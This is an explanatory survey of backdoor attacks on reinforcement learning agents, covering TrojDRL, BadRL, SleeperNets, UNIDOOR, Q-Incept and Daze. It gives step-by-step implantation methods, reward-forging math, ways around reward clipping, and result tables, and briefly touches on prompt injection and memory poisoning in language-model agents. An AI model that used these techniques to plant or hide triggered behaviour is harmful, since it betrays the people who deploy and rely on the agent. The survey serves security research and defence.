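# Backdoors in reinforcement learning agents and language-model agents

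## What a backdoored agent is

A backdoored agent is a trained decision-making program that does its task normally until it observes a particular pattern, object or event, called the trigger, and then takes actions that an attacker chose in advance. This hidden, deliberately planted behaviour is the backdoor, which many researchers call a "Trojan".

A much-cited backdoored agent plays Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) tampered with a small part of its training so that a 3×3 patch of pixels in the upper left corner of the screen acted as the trigger. Without the patch, the agent went through 660 game states on average before it lost a life, compared with 613 for an agent trained without tampering. With the patch on every screen, it lost a life after an average of 24 states. The ball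 takes roughly 20 states to leave the paddle and come back, so the agent was missing the ball almost at once. With the same patch, the agent trained without tampering averaged 723 states. The standard deviations were several hundred states for every figure except the 24, so the differences between 613, 660 and 723 mean little, but the drop to 24 is far larger.

The idea came from image recognition, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described backdoored classifiers in *BadNets* in 2017. *TrojanWorld* (2026) traces its development from those classifiers to agents that act in sequences. In March 2019, Kiourti and colleagues presented their attack as the first of this kind on deep reinforcement learning. Later writers mostly credit them, although Yang and colleagues had posted a paper on backdoors in sequential models a month earlier. Researchers have since extended the idea to language-model agents,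 in which a language model works through a task by calling tools and reading their results. In these agents the action is a tool call, as in *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a state, s, which in Breakout is a short stack of recent screen images, and picks an action, a, such as moving the paddle right. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, r, a number that measures how well things just went. The transition function, T, gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car. The state contains the positions of other road users and the colour of the traffic lights,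 the actions include turning and braking, and the reward is positive when the car gets nearer its destination and negative when it hits something.

They also distinguish the state from the observation, which is what the agent's sensors report and may differ from the state. Many papers on backdoors use "state" for both, but the difference matters because a trigger often changes only the observation. For example, the patch in the corner of the Breakout screen changes the image the agent receives without moving the ball.

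An agent should act to gain later rewards as well as the next one. Its return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task, consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the reward function, the transition function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

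The agent's policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in state s. In the systems discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network. The value, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. When the ball is falling towards the left of the screen, V may be high because a good player will catch it, but Q for "move right" is low. Training makes actions with a high Q more likely. Kiourti and colleagues exploited this by forging rewards so that the attacker's action looked best whenever the patch was present.

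### Two aims held at once

The formal definition needs a way to write "the same state, with the trigger added". Let δ be a function that takes a state s and returns the triggered state δ(s). For an image patch, δ(s) = (1 − m)·s + m·Δ, pixel by pixel, where the mask m is 1 on the nine pixels of the patch and 0 elsewhere, and Δ holds the colour of the patch. Let a⁺ be the target action, π⁺ the backdoored policy, and V⁺ and V the values of the backdoored policy and of an honestly trained one, both in the clean environment. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, then give the attacker two aims:

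- attack success: the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) over states should be as high as possible;
- attack stealth: the average of |V⁺(s) − V(s)| over states should be as low as possible.

A backdoored agent uses a single network to take the attacker's target action in triggered states and behave normally in all others. Either aim is trivial alone. If the target action is to move right, a policy that always moves right takes it in every triggered state, but anyone who watches it play will reject it. A policy with no backdoor is perfectly stealthy but does nothing for the attacker.

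Definitions of the first aim differ. Kiourti and colleagues asked for the greatest possible loss of reward when the trigger is present, whereas the 2024 definition requires only the target action, whatever its consequences. The two usually go together, but the target action may lose little reward. A looser definition replaces the single action with a whole target behaviour. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an infected agent as one that follows a winning policy normally and a failing policy once the trigger appears. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, an agent will hardly ever match a⁺ exactly, so Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, instead measure how far the agent's action is from the target.

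The stealth aim requires only that a backdoored policy achieve about the same value as an honest one in clean states, so the two can still act differently there. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in the probabilities that backdoored policies assign to actions, even when no trigger is present, and bases a defence on them.

The 2024 theory also assumes that triggered states never occur in the clean task, because the two aims would otherwise conflict in those states. In practice, triggered states only need to be rare. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes rarity in its definition of a Trojan, because if the trigger appeared often in normal use, the agent would misbehave often and its users would become suspicious.

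### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues let the agent play an episode without the trigger, then add the trigger to every state of that episode and compute the probability of the target action. These are states that a competent, undisturbed agent visits, so the rate does not show where the agent would end up after taking the target action. Kiourti and colleagues found that, with the trigger present, their targeted attacks produced the target action 99% to 100% of the time. They also reported the number of triggered states before the agent lost a life, which comes closer to measuring damage.

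Benign return is the return the backdoored agent earns when no trigger is present. Researchers often report it as a percentage of an honestly trained agent's return, so 100% means no visible loss of return.

The poisoning rate is the share of training steps, examples or demonstrations that the attacker alters. Even a low rate can mean many alterations, because reinforcement learning uses so much experience. Kiourti and colleagues trained a backdoor into a Breakout agent by altering 0.025% of its training states, which was 20,000 of 80 million. The *SleeperNets* attack stops altering data whenever the backdoor already works every time, which lowered the rate on Breakout to 0.001%.

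The first two measures have to be read together. On Breakout, the *SleeperNets* attack reached 100% on both. On a simulated motorway-merging task, an older attack kept the benign return at 100% but got the target action only 0.2% of the time, so it had planted almost no backdoor. On a car-racing task, the TrojDRL attack reached 73% attack success but cut the benign return to 26.6% of normal, which a buyer would notice. These comparisons come from *SleeperNets*, which proposes a competing attack and tested both older ones in restricted versions. They are therefore better evidence that an attack can achieve one aim without the other than that the older attacks are poor.

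### Backdoors and other kinds of failure

Several other kinds of agent failure look like a backdoor from the outside. You can usually tell them apart by checking whether an honestly trained agent would react to the same input. Kiourti and colleagues include this test as the third condition in their definition, which requires the trigger to leave an honest policy's reward almost unchanged. Their evidence that their attack meets this condition is that the honestly trained Breakout agent survived for 723 states with the patch on its screen.

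Backdoors are most similar to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker modifies after training to make a model err. That attacker looks for a weakness in a network nobody has tampered with, while a backdoor attacker has to create the weakness first and then show the agent the trigger. NIST therefore lists backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

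A Bitcoin-trading agent in *SleeperNets* illustrates the difference between a backdoor and an adversarial example. The researchers wanted a trigger that would make the agent bet everything on a falling price, so they added a separate on/off signal to the market figures it reads. The signal is unrelated to the market, so it gives a trader no reason to sell. If they had instead altered one of the figures, such as the opening price, the bet might have been the right response to the altered figure, and the attack would have been closer to an adversarial example.

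The test has limits. Some adversarial examples work on only one network, so an input that fools the suspect agent may not fool an honest agent with different weights, even if nobody planted anything in either. A buyer also rarely has an honest version of the same agent for comparison. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year detection programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in which detectors kept raising false alarms over plain errors and adversarial examples. The evaluators reduced the problem, but did not remove it, by making their test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could.

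The same programme found what it called natural Trojans. A model can learn a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it much like a trigger. A model trained on the same data without tampering would probably have the same flaw. Because nobody planted it, the flaw falls outside the definition of a backdoor, but it is still a risk to whoever deploys the model.

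Reese and colleagues point out that a model that fails consistently on one kind of input but does well on the rest may have a backdoor or may simply be poorly trained. Ordinary training failure is easier to recognise in an agent that plays badly all the time, because its benign return is low.

In games between agents, an opponent can also make a well-trained player lose by behaving strangely. Gleave and colleagues studied such opponents in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), where the victims had been trained normally and the opponent learned to exploit their existing weaknesses. A backdoor can look identical during play, since its trigger may be a particular move by the opponent, one of the two kinds of trigger that *PolicyGuard* considers. To tell them apart, one can play the same moves against a normally trained agent. If that agent also fails, the opponent has found a general weakness.

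Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which an attacker hides instructions in outside text, such as a web page or an email. An application then combines this text with its designer's instructions and gives both to the model. The attack does not alter the model's weights, and a model trained without tampering may well follow the hidden instructions too. Some attacks fall between backdoors and prompt injection, such as those that alter an agent's stored memory but not its model, and they need a separate discussion.

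### Who the attacker may be

The most powerful attacker is an outsourced trainer. Training is expensive, so a client may hand the job to a service provider, who can then change the states, actions and rewards at every step. IARPA's programme assumed a buyer who, like this client, receives a finished model and has to decide whether to trust it.

A supplier of environments has less freedom. In the second scenario of Kiourti and colleagues, the client runs the training but uses an environment that the attacker built or altered. The attacker can change the states and rewards the agent sees but cannot choose its actions, and the client may be watching. In 2026, Rathbun and colleagues described an attack that works even when the attacker can neither see nor change the rewards. A malicious simulator developer is in this position because common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo take in actions and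 return states, while the user's own code computes the reward. A data supplier is in a similar position to an environment supplier when an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. *UBA-ORL* (2026) credits an earlier attack, BAFFLE, with first planting a backdoor through such a dataset.

*SleeperNets* assumes an attacker who has broken into the training machine. The attacker can wait until an episode ends, review it, and then choose which steps to alter before the agent learns from them. This makes the attack strong, but according to the 2026 paper, which has the same lead author, it often requires malware with direct access to the machine's memory.

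An attacker can add a backdoor to an agent that has already been trained. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes a sound agent, changes some of its weights, and uploads it again to a public repository such as Hugging Face under a nearly identical name. The paper also describes an attacker who corrupts a shared software library. In its example, the attacker alters the buffer that stores an agent's recent experience during training, so every agent trained with that library acquires the backdoor, and retraining with the same code puts it back. To show that this is plausible, the paper cites known attacks on ordinary software, including a malicious package that posed as a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch.

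## Implanting a trigger by forging rewards

A reinforcement learning agent learns to repeat actions that earn reward. An attacker who can add a trigger to some of its training states and change the rewards that follow can teach it to take a chosen action when the trigger appears. TrojDRL, published by Kiourti and colleagues in 2019, is the simplest version of this attack. Later attacks mostly differ from it in which states the attacker alters, when the attacker alters them, and how large the forged rewards are.

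### TrojDRL

Kiourti and colleagues attacked an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V(s), the value of each state. The algorithm computes the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the agent's average action in that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to give the target action a high advantage in triggered states and leave everything else unchanged.

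At regular intervals during training, the attack runs through four steps:

1. The environment produces a state, and the attacker stamps the patch on it before the agent sees it.
2. The agent picks an action, which the attacker may overrule.
3. The attacker replaces the real reward with +1 if the action was the target action and −1 if it was any other.
4. The algorithm updates both networks as usual, with the forged reward mixed in among the real ones.

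The −1 matters as much as the +1 because punishing the other actions keeps V low. If the attacker rewarded every action in triggered states, the critic would learn that these states are good whatever the agent does. V would rise to match Q, and the target action would lose its advantage.

In the strong version of the attack, which suits an outsourced trainer, the attacker also controls the agent's actions. The attacker forces the target action in half of the triggered states and a different action in the rest, so the agent gets many examples of both. In the weak version, which suits a supplier of environments, the attacker must wait for the agent to choose the target action itself. The wait is short early in training, when the agent acts almost at random. On Breakout, the weak version did about as much damage as the strong one.

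In the untargeted version, the attacker substitutes a random action whenever the trigger is present and gives each one a reward of +1, so the agent learns to act at random when it sees the trigger. This version needed more altered data than the targeted one. For the game Crazy Climber, Kiourti and colleagues altered 80,000 states, or about 8,900 for each available action.

The targeted versions reached hit rates of 99% to 100% across six Atari games with only 20,000 altered states, or one in every 4,000. Smaller patches required more altered states. An agent trained without the attack almost always spread its choices over several actions. The forged rewards did not stand out because the games' rewards were already scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

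### Choosing the states that matter

Kiourti and colleagues spaced their altered states evenly, regardless of what was happening in the game. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2024), argue that this wastes effort. In the opening state of Breakout, for instance, a wrong move may have no effect on whether the player later loses a life. They define the attack value of a state as

V_A(s) = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, target action),

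where Q\* is the action value for a player who plays perfectly from then on. If the target action is to move right, the attack value is large when the ball is about to land on the left and close to zero when the ball is far from the paddle. The attacker keeps a list of the attack values met so far, alters a state only if it ranks near the top of that list, and stops when the budget runs out.

Cui and colleagues made two other changes. They gave the smallest positive reward that each game offers, instead of 1 every time. They also tuned the trigger so that learning the backdoor would change the network's weights in nearly the same direction as learning the game. They reasoned that the network would otherwise forget the trigger during the long stretches of clean training between altered states.

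BadRL reached an attack success rate of 100% in Pong, Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders with 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps altered. In the same comparison, TrojDRL reached 99% in Pong, 27% in Breakout, 35% in Q\*bert and 16% in Space Invaders. Kiourti and colleagues had altered roughly ten times as many steps, so the comparison shows that TrojDRL becomes less effective when altered data are scarce, which does not contradict their original results.

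The attacker needs more access to achieve these savings. Estimating Q\* requires a simulator of the victim's task, which may be hard to get if the task is proprietary. Cui and colleagues call their attack "black-box" because the attacker need not know the victim's training algorithm. But as Rathbun and colleagues point out in *SleeperNets*, tuning the trigger requires gradients from the victim's own policy network, and an attacker who can read those already has extensive access to the training process.

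### Why a fixed forged reward can fail

TrojDRL and BadRL both pay a fixed amount, +c for the target action and −c for any other. This can fail because an agent weighs the forged reward against everything it expects to earn later. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. An agent in a start state has two actions. Action a earns nothing at once but 1 on every later step, forever. The target action, a⁺, ends the episode with nothing. The return for action a is

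γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which is 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Now the attacker adds the trigger to the start state and forges the reward there. The later states are clean, so they still pay their real rewards. The agent's two choices are worth:

- target action: c + 0 = c
- action a: −c + 99

The target action is better only if c > 99 − c, so c must exceed 49.5. With TrojDRL's rewards of ±1, the target action is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 98, so the agent ignores the trigger. At γ = 0.999, c would have to exceed 499.5, and the threshold grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Forcing the agent to take the target action, as the strong version of TrojDRL does, does not help, because the action still earns only c however often the agent tries it. In Breakout, a player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, which is probably why ±1 was enough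 there.

An attacker could respond by choosing a very large c, but that endangers the other aim, normal behaviour without the trigger. *SleeperNets* contains a second example, in which the agent can take a short or a long route to a finish. Each state along the way has a probability β of carrying the trigger, and in a triggered state the agent receives a reward of c for taking the target action. The long route has one more state, which adds βc to the expected reward. If the reward for finishing is R, finishing a step later reduces its discounted value by (1 − γ)R. The agent will therefore prefer the long route whenever βc > (1 − γ)R. At γ = 0.99 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, this happens once c is more than twice R. The agent then takes the long route even when no trigger appears, and its benign return falls.

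In experiments also, larger forged rewards generally made the backdoor stronger and the agent worse at its real task. Highway Merge is a simulated driving task in which the agent should move left to make room for a car joining the motorway, and the target action is to merge right. When Rathbun and colleagues raised c from 10 to 40, the attack success of the weak form of TrojDRL rose from 4.3% to 57.2%, while its benign return fell from 98% of normal to about 90%. Raising c to 50 brought no further gain. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried a range of fixed rewards on 38 backdoors in six simple control tasks and found no value that worked for all of them.

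### SleeperNets: altering the record after the episode

TrojDRL and BadRL alter data during the episode. The attacker sees a state, decides immediately whether to add the trigger, watches the agent act and sets the reward, without knowing how the episode will turn out. A SleeperNets attacker instead adds the trigger and forged rewards to the record of a finished episode, so the attacker knows what the agent earned after each step and can choose forged rewards that cancel it out.

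Let s′ be the state that follows, and let V′ be the value of a state in the altered task. For a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

1[a = a⁺] − γV′(s′),

where the first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it did not. The second term removes the value of everything that comes later. The attacker also corrects the reward of the step just before a triggered state, by adding

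γV′(s′) − γV′(δ(s′)),

where s′ is now the state that received the trigger and δ(s′) is its triggered version. This compensates the earlier step for leading into a state whose value the attacker has changed.

Two short calculations show why this works. The value of any state is the average, over the agent's actions and the states they lead to, of the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. In a triggered state this is

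V′(δ(s)) = average of (1[a = a⁺] − γV′(s′) + γV′(s′)) = average of 1[a = a⁺] = π(a⁺ | δ(s)).

Future rewards cancel out, so the value of a triggered state is the probability that the agent takes the target action there. The agent can raise this value only by taking that action more often, and the value reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent always takes it.

From a clean state, the next state may or may not carry the trigger. If it does not, the step contributes R + γV′(s′), where R is the real reward. If it does, the step contributes

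R + γV′(s′) − γV′(δ(s′)) + γV′(δ(s′)) = R + γV′(s′),

which is the same. So V′ obeys exactly the equation that defines V, the value in the clean task. The two cannot differ, because any gap between them at one state would have to equal γ times the average gap at the states that follow. The largest gap would then be no bigger than γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1 it must be zero.

Both results hold for every policy, so the optimal policy for the altered task always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal for the clean task. An unmodified algorithm that maximizes return will therefore find a policy that meets both of the attacker's aims.

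In the earlier example, the state that action a leads to is worth 100, since it gives a reward of 1 now and 99 later. The forged reward for a is 0 − 0.99 × 100 = −99, and the forged reward for the target action is 1 − 0 = 1. Action a is then worth −99 + 99 = 0 in total, and the target action is worth 1. The target action is better by the same margin at any discount factor, and the attacker does not have to guess c. The correction would also matter if another clean state led to this start state. The clean start state is worth 99 and its triggered version at most 1, so without the correction the earlier state would look much worse than it is.

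A real attacker does not know V′. SleeperNets estimates it by adding up the discounted rewards the agent later collected in the recorded episode, which is possible only because the episode is over. It also has two settings that depart from the theory: α scales how much of the future value the attacker subtracts, from none at 0 to all of it at 1, and c scales the reward for the target action. The attacker randomly picks which steps to alter. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which attacks a small wheeled robot, describes SleeperNets as selecting critical states, but the published procedure has no such step.

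### Results on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks on agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. To make the comparison fair, they used the weak form of TrojDRL and gave BadRL a fixed trigger instead of a tuned one. In the table, the first figure is the attack success rate and the second is the benign return as a percentage of the return of an agent trained without an attack, capped at 100%.

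| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL (weak) | BadRL (fixed trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Trade BTC (Bitcoin trading) | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
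| Q\*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

Only SleeperNets succeeded every time. TrojDRL was nearly as good on the two Atari games and on Bitcoin trading, but did worse on the driving and navigation tasks. BadRL did poorly on Highway Merge because very few states in that task have a high attack value, so the attacker hardly ever altered anything and the agent had almost nothing to learn the trigger from.

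Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and in some cases the runs differed widely. TrojDRL's 73.0% on Car Racing has a standard deviation of 46.7 points, which two runs near 100% and one near 19% would produce. The comparison slightly favours SleeperNets, because the researchers reported each attack's best result after trying six combinations of settings for SleeperNets but only two for each of the others.

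The theory does not explain all of the success either. The 100% on Highway Merge seems to come from runs with α at 0 and c at 40, where the attacker subtracted no future value from the triggered step. With α at 1 and c at 10, the attack reached 99.3%. In the α = 0 runs, the attacker still corrected the preceding step and edited finished episodes, which was evidently enough to beat TrojDRL by a wide margin at the same c. One likely reason is that a SleeperNets attacker never shows the agent the trigger while the agent is driving. TrojDRL does, so an agent that has begun to learn the backdoor will merge right during training and crash. On Car Racing, however, the subtraction was essential, with attack success at about 23% with α at 0 and at least 97% with α at 1.

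### What the proof assumes, and what gives the attack away

The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that no two clean states look the same once the trigger is added. The second assumption is needed because the attacker must know the underlying clean state to make the right corrections. An image patch violates it if two screens differ only in the pixels the patch covers. This hardly matters in practice, because the attacker sees the clean state before altering it.

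The guarantee also applies only to an optimal policy and to an attacker who knows the exact values. In practice, training algorithms find approximately optimal policies, and the sum of rewards from a single episode is a noisy estimate of a value. The evidence that the attack works with neural networks therefore comes from the experiments, while the proof explains why the attack should not depend much on the task.

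A more practical weakness is the size of the forged rewards. In the example, the attacker writes −99 into the record of a task whose real rewards are all 0 or 1. At γ = 0.999, the forged reward would be −999. In their 2025 paper, Rathbun and colleagues found that unrestricted SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks on Q\*bert, where real rewards lie between 0 and 1, produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. A simple check for rewards outside the normal range would catch both attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes much of the forged signal. An attacker may therefore be unable to forge rewards that are large enough to reliably teach the backdoor but small enough to look normal.

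The attacker also has to break into the training machine. In the conference version of *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues defend this assumption by citing Verizon's 2024 count of 5,175 breaches. That count is evidence that intruders often get into servers, but not that any of them has tampered with an agent's training.

### Continuous actions

In all six SleeperNets tasks, the agent chose from a short list of actions, in some cases because the researchers had divided a continuous range into steps. Many robots instead output exact forces or speeds. Kiourti and colleagues left such agents to future work, and Ma and colleagues designed UNIDOOR to handle both kinds of agent.

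Ma and colleagues count a continuous action as a hit if it lies within a set distance of the target, 0.05 in their experiments. An untrained agent rarely gets that close. If an action consists of three forces, each between −1 and 1, an agent choosing at random would hit a typical target about once in 15,000 tries. An attacker who waits for a hit, as in the weak form of TrojDRL, would almost never get to give the reward. In UNIDOOR, the attacker therefore overwrites some of the actions in the agent's stored experience with the target action plus a little random noise. Other triggered steps keep the agent's own action and usually receive the negative reward, so the agent also learns which actions to avoid.

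UNIDOOR also replaces the fixed reward with one that changes during training. The attacker waits until the agent has begun to learn its real task, because a backdoor is easier to learn and could otherwise dominate training. The attacker then tracks the agent's return and the attack success rate, raising the forged reward if the backdoor lags behind and lowering it if the return starts to fall. The adjustments shrink until the reward settles on a single value. Unlike SleeperNets, UNIDOOR offers no guarantee of success, but it does not require the attacker to estimate the value of each state.

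Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on 11 tasks, some with several agents. It averaged 85.0% attack success and 93.9% of normal performance without the trigger. They compared it with the reward rules of four earlier methods. TrojDRL's rule averaged 57.6% attack success. The best of the four gave a bonus of 10 for the target action and reached 73.6%, but it cut normal performance to 75.4%. SleeperNets was not among the four, so there is no direct comparison between the two newer attacks.

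Tests on three simulated robots with continuous actions show what the adjustable reward contributes. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TrojDRL's rewards of ±1 produced the target action 99.5% of the time but left the robot with only 44.2% of its normal performance. UNIDOOR produced the target action less often, 84.6% of the time, but the robot behaved much more normally, keeping 81.9% of its performance. Across the three robots, UNIDOOR's attack success fell from 88.8% to 42.1% when the attacker did not overwrite actions, and to 1.1% when the attacker did not adjust the reward. The second drop must depend on the reward's starting value, since TrojDRL's fixed ±1 reached at least 95% on the same robots.

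UNIDOOR works less well in harder conditions. With several backdoors in one agent, average attack success was 67.7%. When the attacker started from an agent someone else had already trained, average attack success was 74.5% over six single-agent tasks, and only 33.3% on a two-legged walking robot. Ma and colleagues suggest that a network becomes less able to learn new behaviour as it trains. If so, forging rewards would work poorly for an attacker who downloads a finished agent and wants to republish it with a backdoor.

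*TooBadRL* (2025) instead optimises the trigger, including when the attacker inserts it, which of the agent's measurements it changes, and what values it sets them to. On three tasks with continuous actions, the paper reports attack success between 97% and 98%, with performance close to normal when the trigger is absent. UNIDOOR scored between 82% and 89% on tasks with the same names, but each paper chose its own backdoors and target actions, so those choices may explain as much of the gap as the methods do.

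## Implanting a trigger without forging rewards

The simplest defence against forged rewards is to accept only rewards that the task could produce. A training program can clip rewards, replacing any value outside the task's natural range with the nearest value inside it, or it can raise an alarm when it finds one. Both measures require little computation, and on most tasks they stop TrojDRL and SleeperNets. An attacker can evade them by keeping forged rewards within the range and altering something else as well, or by leaving rewards alone.

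### Why clipping works

TrojDRL and SleeperNets must forge rewards that outweigh everything the agent expects to earn later, but clipping limits the rewards they can forge. In the earlier worked example, action a leads to later rewards worth 99, while the target action ends the episode and leads to none. Real rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so after clipping the attacker can give at most 1 for the target action and no less than 0 for action a. The target action is then worth 1, and action a is still worth 99. The two attacks calculate their forged rewards differently, but both end up with these same values after clipping. Rathbun and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that both attacks fail on this example at any discount factor above one half, which covers nearly all practical training.

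### Q-Incept: rewriting the action

The same paper introduces an attack, Q-Incept, that works within these limits. Like SleeperNets, it alters the records of finished episodes in the training machine's memory, but it changes the recorded actions as well as the states and rewards. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train a separate network on the agent's experience to estimate the value of each action.
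2. Score every recorded step by how far its estimated value lies above or below the agent's average, and favour steps with large scores in either direction.
3. Add the trigger to the stored observation of each chosen step.
4. If the step scored above average, replace the stored action with the target action. Otherwise, leave the action as it was.
5. Set the reward to the highest real reward seen so far if the stored action is now the target action, and to the lowest if it is not. Adjust the reward of the step before to compensate, within the same limits.

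At the rewritten steps, the agent took a good action other than the target action, and good results followed, but in the altered record those results follow the target action. The poor steps keep their own actions, so the agent also learns that other choices turn out badly when the trigger is present. Q-Incept still forges rewards, but a range check cannot catch it because every forged value lies between the lowest and highest rewards the task has already produced.

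In the worked example, suppose the agent took action a in the start state and earned 1 on every later step. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored start state, replaces a with the target action and sets the reward to 1. In the altered record, the target action is worth 1 + 99 = 100, while action a in the same triggered state is worth at most 99. The target action is worth at least 1 more at any discount factor, because both actions now lead to the same future.

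Rathbun and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised attack where the attacker knows the best action in every state, the optimal policy always takes the target action in triggered states and remains optimal in the clean task. Every reward stays within the natural range. A real attacker can only estimate the best action, so experiments are needed to test whether the estimate is good enough.

The table gives each attack's success rate, which is the average probability that the agent takes the target action in triggered states. All three attacks were restricted to rewards within the range of real rewards. Each figure is averaged over five training runs.

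| Task (poisoning rate) | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert (0.3%) | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger (0.3%) | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pac-Man (0.3%) | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout (0.1%) | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (0.1%) | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2, network defence (1%) | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge (10%) | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Clipping does defend against the two older attacks. In later tests without reward limits, SleeperNets reached 100% on Q\*bert, Frogger and Pac-Man at the same stated poisoning rate. Clipping gives no protection on Breakout, where the target action was to stand still. Standing still usually does the player no harm, so even a reward of 1 is enough to teach it.

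Q-Incept did worst on Highway Merge, even when it altered one step in ten. All rewards in that task are positive, so the attacker cannot impose a penalty, and agents learn the task so quickly that the attacker's network has little time to train. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a value network trained in advance, success rose to 93.4%, which suggests that poor value estimates were the main obstacle. On CAGE-2, success fell below 5% when they ran the attack without rewriting any actions, so the attack depends mostly on that rewriting.

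Q-Incept needs the same deep access to the training machine as SleeperNets, and training its extra network slows the victim's training. On one desktop machine, Q\*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets. A defender could compare the stored actions with a separate log of the actions sent to the environment, since the two would differ at every step where the attack had rewritten the action. But an intruder who can alter the stored actions might be able to alter the log too.

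### Daze: punishing the agent through the simulator

A malicious simulator developer has none of this access and cannot see or change the rewards, which the victim's own code computes. Rathbun and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that such a developer could use, called Daze, which makes the agent perform badly if it ignores the trigger.

The simulator behaves normally most of the time, but occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns. What happens next depends on the agent's response:

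- If the agent takes the target action, or one close enough to it, the simulator does not carry the action out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent carries on as if nothing had happened.
- If the agent does anything else, it becomes "dazed". For the next few steps, the simulator ignores the agent's choices and carries out random actions instead.

The random actions usually go badly, and the victim's reward code correctly records the poor results. The agent therefore learns from genuine rewards to take the target action whenever it sees the trigger. The target action doesn't hurt the agent during training because the simulator never carries it out, so its real consequences come only after deployment.

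Two details make the backdoor easier to learn. The simulator marks every dazed state, for instance with visual noise, so the agent can tell these states from normal ones and does not learn that normal states lead to bad outcomes. The penalty also lasts longer the further the agent's action is from the target action. In the main experiments, it lasted eight steps per unit of distance. An agent with continuous actions can therefore learn which way to adjust them, even if it has never taken the target action.

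The attack assumes that acting at random is worse than acting sensibly. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy "reasonable" if, in every state, its expected return is higher than if it chose its next action at random. They assume that for every unreasonable policy, some reasonable policy does better in every state. Nearly any task worth training an agent for should come close to meeting this condition. It can fail in particular states, such as a fork between two equally short paths, but a dazed agent will usually soon reach a state where random actions lower its return.

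Under this assumption, the paper proves two theorems about any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator. First, the policy takes the target action in every triggered state, because any other action leads to a spell of random actions. Second, the policy is also optimal in the clean task, because an agent that takes the target action whenever it is triggered is never dazed, and so faces the original task in all other states. Both theorems apply only to optimal policies, and an agent that is still learning will spend some of its training dazed.

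### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three standard simulated robots and on two tasks of their own, with the trigger in 1% of training steps. They counted an attack as successful when every component of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the table, the first figure is the attack success rate and the second is the benign return.

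| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% / 1,628 | 20.3% / 604 | 3.3% / 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% / 2,322 | 25.6% / 985 | 7.5% / 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% / −5.1 | 65.5% / −15.8 | 0.0% / −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% / 227 | 65.5% / 224 | 99.8% / 159 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% / 393 | 5.4% / 375 | 74.5% / 404 | 441 |

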